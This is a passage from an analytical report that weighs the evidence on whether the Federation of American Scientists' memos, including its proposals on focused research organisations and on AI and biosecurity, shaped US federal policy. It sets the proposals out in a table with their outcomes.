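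FAS has made other large claims. It wrote in its 2022 annual report that more than a dozen Day One memos "became law" when President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, a large package of spending on semiconductors and research, though it acknowledged that the act took years of work by many people. Elsewhere FAS uses softer words, such as "helped seed" and "in part". These are probably accurate but almost impossible to check, since anyone who argued for a policy can say they helped to inspire it. Correa's opening letter in the latest report, *2025 Annual Report*, listed AI's effect on biological risks among the subjects where FAS had a lasting impact that year. The letter gave no new totals and named no federal decision on the subject.

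### A test for influence

Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the proposal come before officials had settled on the policy?
2. Do the two match on something specific, such as an unusual term, a sum of money or the choice of agency?
3. Is there a known route from the author to the people who decided?
4. Would the result have been unlikely without the proposal?

Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to check, but also the weakest. A match between a proposal and a decision is better evidence when it is specific. Dozens of groups wanted the government to test AI models for biological risks, but few would independently have asked for a $10 million test facility run by the Energy Department, as Moulange and Rose did. A project name that sounds like something from an FAS memo can also mislead. The Defense Department has announced a "Digital Biosecurity Forge"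 with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to GovConWire, but the name doesn't show what the project will do or who thought of it.

The hardest question is how far federal decisions can be traced to the Federation. In a 1997 study, the political scientist Michael Mintrom approached this kind of question by comparing American states. He found that legislatures were more likely to consider and pass school-choice laws where policy entrepreneurs were promoting them. His method can't be used for federal decisions because it requires many governments to compare, and there is only one federal government.

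Even the people involved may not know whether a federal decision began with a Federation proposal. John Kingdon concluded from his interviews in Washington that ideas can come from anywhere, and that tracing one to its origin leads to an endless series of earlier versions. He thought it more useful to ask why an idea caught on. An official who writes a policy may have come across the same suggestion in a memo, a meeting and a colleague's email, and may remember only the last. Colleagues then rewrite the draft. The memo's writer sees only that the final text resembles the memo.

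In *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), Donald Abelson compared think tanks by their media mentions and appearances before legislative committees, but warned that these measure visibility more than influence. The same caution applies to FAS's report that more than 40 congressional offices asked its AI team for help or briefings. The requests show that FAS had access, but not what the offices did with the advice.

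The AI Action Plan of July 2025 shows why influence is hard to trace. Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* names three senior officials as its authors and describes months of collaboration across the government. Just Security reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many research groups had sent advice. Several then recognised their own ideas in the result. MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, wrote that it included proposals from Americans for Responsible Innovation on biosecurity, incident response and tests for national security risks. In *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation identified its own recommendations on scientific data in the plan. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025) saw many of its concerns reflected in the executive orders on AI. Even if all these matches are real, the groups cannot all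 have been decisive.

### Focused research organisations

Outside biosecurity, FAS has a stronger case that it influenced federal decisions. In the Day One memo *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) proposed a new kind of institution, the focused research organisation (FRO). An FRO is an independent team that works on one scientific problem, is run like a start-up and closes after a set time. It might build a cheaper way to map the brain. Rodriques and Marblestone argued that universities reward individual credit too much to support this kind of teamwork, and that companies cannot profit from the results quickly enough. They wanted the next administration to create 16 FROs in four years for about $1 billion.

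The government did not do so. In *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, Correa (2026) recalled championing the idea in 2020 and finding that federal agencies "weren't ready for the experiment". Philanthropists funded FROs first. In October 2021 Schmidt Futures (2021) announced Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up FROs, with one team working on brain mapping and another on unusual microbes. Marblestone, who leads Convergent Research, told Correa in FAS's *Team Science needs Teamwork* that it had launched ten FROs by December 2025. He also said that more than 30 philanthropic organisations had paid for FROs. Correa put their support at "hundreds of millions" of dollars.

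Nearly five years after the memo, the federal AI Action Plan recommended long-term agreements with FROs to speed up AI and AI-enabled science, according to Marblestone and Gamick in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*. In May 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a competition for "X-Labs", independent teams that are paid as they reach agreed milestones. NSF plans to spend up to $1.5 billion on them over ten years.

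The action plan's timing fits, and its use of the memo's own term is a specific match. The idea's path to philanthropic money is also known, but it ran mostly outside FAS. Tom Kalil, who helped launch Convergent Research while working at Schmidt Futures, later described that path on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation (with Matt Clancy)*. Marblestone told him he would devote the next stage of his career to the idea. Kalil got him a fellowship, and the two spent a year asking more than 100 scientists and engineers which problems an FRO could solve. Schmidt Futures had also backed the Day One Project, so the memo and the institution that carried it out shared a funder.

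It is less clear how the idea got from there to the White House. The working FROs made it much easier to endorse, but no public record shows who put it in the plan, and the Foundation for American Innovation had also recommended FROs. The plan would probably not have mentioned FROs if Rodriques and Marblestone had never developed the idea. They may not have needed FAS, because a determined author with a wealthy supporter could have published the proposal elsewhere, but FAS did give them an early platform, a format that officials could use and an advocate in Correa.

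FAS has a weaker claim to X-Labs. The name appeared in *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, a proposal by the Institute for Progress (IFP) in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook. IFP suggested $10–50 million a year for each organisation, the same range NSF gave when it announced the pilot in December 2025. The 2020 memo had suggested roughly $5–15 million. According to Heterodox STEM's *The Institute for Progress and Science*, IFP had also worked with NSF on research funding experiments since 2023 and influenced the programme. Correa credited IFP's Caleb Watney as well. NSF thanked "emerging and established think tanks" without naming any.

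But IFP's proposal can be traced partly to FAS. One of its three kinds of X-Lab closely resembles an FRO. IFP's earlier memo on independent research organisations, *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022), came out of an accelerator that IFP ran with the Day One Project. FAS helped develop the general idea, and IFP turned it into a proposal close to what NSF announced.

### The proposals on AI and biology

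The evidence is much thinner for AI and biosecurity. The table covers 13 requests for federal action that FAS published, co-signed or helped to draft. It leaves out the request for managed access, which FAS addressed to companies, and the memos on farming and biological data, which were mainly about other subjects. A policy counts as adopted if the government had issued it by early December 2026, even if its requirements take effect later.

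| Proposal | Outcome | Evidence for or against a link |
|---|---|---|
| Health department assessments of AI's biological risks (two Senate bills, 2023) | Not adopted | FAS reports helping the senators' staff, but Congress did not pass the bills |
| Federal tests of design tools (Moulange and Rose, 2023) | Partly adopted | Order 14110 had already called for biological evaluations |
| Checklists and review committees (Crook, 2023) | Partly adopted in 2024, then dropped | OSTP was already consulting on the research rules |
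| A monitored cloud for design tools (Curtis, 2023) | Not adopted | NSF kept to its earlier plan to serve American researchers |
| DNA screening that can catch AI designs (Rath, 2023) | Partly adopted | HHS had suggested testing suppliers' systems two months before the memo |
| Checks at automated laboratories (Alexanian, 2023) | Not adopted | FAS and three partners put similar ideas to the NSCEB in 2024 |
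| Screening by every DNA supplier (joint response, 2024) | Not adopted | Many groups sought the same law, and the bills are pending |
| Early warning of dangerous capabilities (Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) | Not adopted | FAS sent the idea to the White House in 2025 |
| A hub for AI incident reports (2024) | Partly adopted | Other groups claim the plan's incident measures |
| Continued support for the AI Safety Institute (2025) | Adopted without a documented link | The institute already existed, and other groups asked for the same |
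| Wider DNA screening and clearer reporting (roundtable, 2026) | Adopted without a documented link | President Trump had ordered a new screening policy eight months earlier |
| A standing programme to measure uplift (roundtable, 2026) | Not adopted | CAISI was already testing models for biological risks |
| A single body for biosecurity (Evans, 2026) | Not adopted | The Senate bill's review of agencies came before the paper |

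The government adopted two of the 13 proposals, partly adopted four and did not adopt seven. No documented link connects either of the adopted proposals to the government's decision. These judgements are rough. For instance, someone who thought NIST's tests of DNA screeners had little to do with Rath's memo would move the memo's proposal down a category, but no reasonable change would produce a documented link.

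In its two clearest successes, FAS asked the government to continue or extend something it was already doing. The House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) traces CAISI to the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and restructured the institute in June 2025, three months after FAS had asked the White House to support it. The request was worth making because the administration could have closed the institute. But CAISI's agreements with AI companies gave officials a good reason to keep it regardless of FAS's advice.

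FAS's involvement is best documented for two failed bills on AI and biosecurity, which Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd introduced in 2023 with technical assistance from FAS. The bills would have directed the health department's preparedness office to assess the risks and prepare for them. FAS's account of its role is plausible because congressional staff often ask outside experts to check a draft, but it does not show whether FAS suggested the bills or only improved the wording.

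Of the proposals that officials partly adopted, Crook's memo was published closest to the federal decision. FAS released it about five months before the 2024 guidance on computational research, which would have been enough time to add a paragraph to a policy in preparation. But the guidance contained none of the memo's distinctive features, and there is no sign that the officials who wrote it had read the memo.

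FAS may have influenced a federal decision even where no public record links the two. Federal policies seldom cite the memos their drafters have read, and FAS holds many of its briefings in private. Emails or early drafts released under freedom of information law could reveal a link, as could an official's account of how a passage was written. FAS could help by publishing a list of the decisions it counts as successes, with the evidence for each.

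### Other explanations

Executive Order 14110 accounts for much of the apparent match between the 2023 memos and later federal policy. The memos quoted the order and fitted their proposals to it, and officials were carrying out the same order, so some resemblance was inevitable. The sprint could in theory have influenced the order while both were in preparation, but nothing suggests that it did.

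The central idea of screening DNA orders was also much older. DNA companies and biosecurity specialists had campaigned for it for well over a decade before FAS joined them. Epstein and colleagues describe policy studies that recommended uniform screening after companies began developing software for it in the mid-2000s. Industry later turned the government's voluntary guidance into its own standards, which it updated in 2017.

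Other organisations often had better access on the same subject. In early 2025 Johns Hopkins and NTI pressed the White House on DNA screening, but FAS did not do so in its comment. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the open letter of June 2026. If officials needed outside encouragement to finish the screening policy, it more likely came from that letter than from the five policy options in FAS's roundtable report.

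People move between FAS and government, which makes it even harder to assign credit. Evans came to FAS from the NSCEB, so in that case ideas probably passed from the commission to FAS. Titus and FAS's former OSTP staff have also worked for both. People with similar careers tend to read the same papers and reach similar conclusions, and would probably do so even if FAS published nothing.

FAS may also have influenced federal decisions through the people it placed in government. In 2023 it placed 71 of its Impact Fellows, experts on temporary assignments, in federal posts. But the specialisms it listed in 2022 were wildfire, cybersecurity in education and sustainable supply chains. Unless a fellow is shown to have worked on AI or biosecurity policy, the placements are weak evidence of FAS's influence in those areas.

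### Effects other than adoption

A memo can be useful without changing a policy. Some memo authors have kept working on the subject in positions where they can do more about it. Kraprayoon and O'Brien joined FAS's AI safety fellowship, Crook moved on to controls on pathogen data, and Alexanian went to Sentinel Bio, which can fund projects as well as recommend them. All of them had relevant expertise before FAS chose them, so their later work is not evidence that the memos advanced their careers. Writing the memos may still have given them some useful contacts and practice in writing for officials.

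FAS proposals can also take effect outside the federal government. Grace Wickerson's FAS memo on bias in medical devices led the University of Maryland Medical System to study how racial bias in pulse oximeters affects patients, according to FAS. Hospitals can start such a study without waiting for a regulator. In AI and biology, companies that offer design services could also adopt Curtis's access controls without waiting for one, and cloud labs could check their customers as Alexanian suggested.

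FAS also keeps old proposals available for new officials, as it did when it adapted Moulange and Rose's testing programme for the Trump administration. This takes few resources, and it fits Kingdon's view that solutions often go unused until a political opening appears. But old memos need updating. Alexanian's plan relied on categories of dual-use research that the government has since replaced, and Curtis wrote his before companies began connecting general-purpose models to dozens of biological tools.

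While the FRO memo was awaiting federal action, philanthropists paid for working examples, which let officials see what they were being asked to support. Most of the AI and biology proposals have no such examples. The closest equivalent may be Sentinel Bio's new programme on automated laboratories and other bioscience services. If it produces customer checks that laboratories are willing to use, NSF could require them at the 20 automated laboratory sites it is funding. It took four years and ten months for FROs to be included in a federal plan. If the Bio x AI proposals took as long, they would be included in October 2028, a few weeks before the next presidential election.
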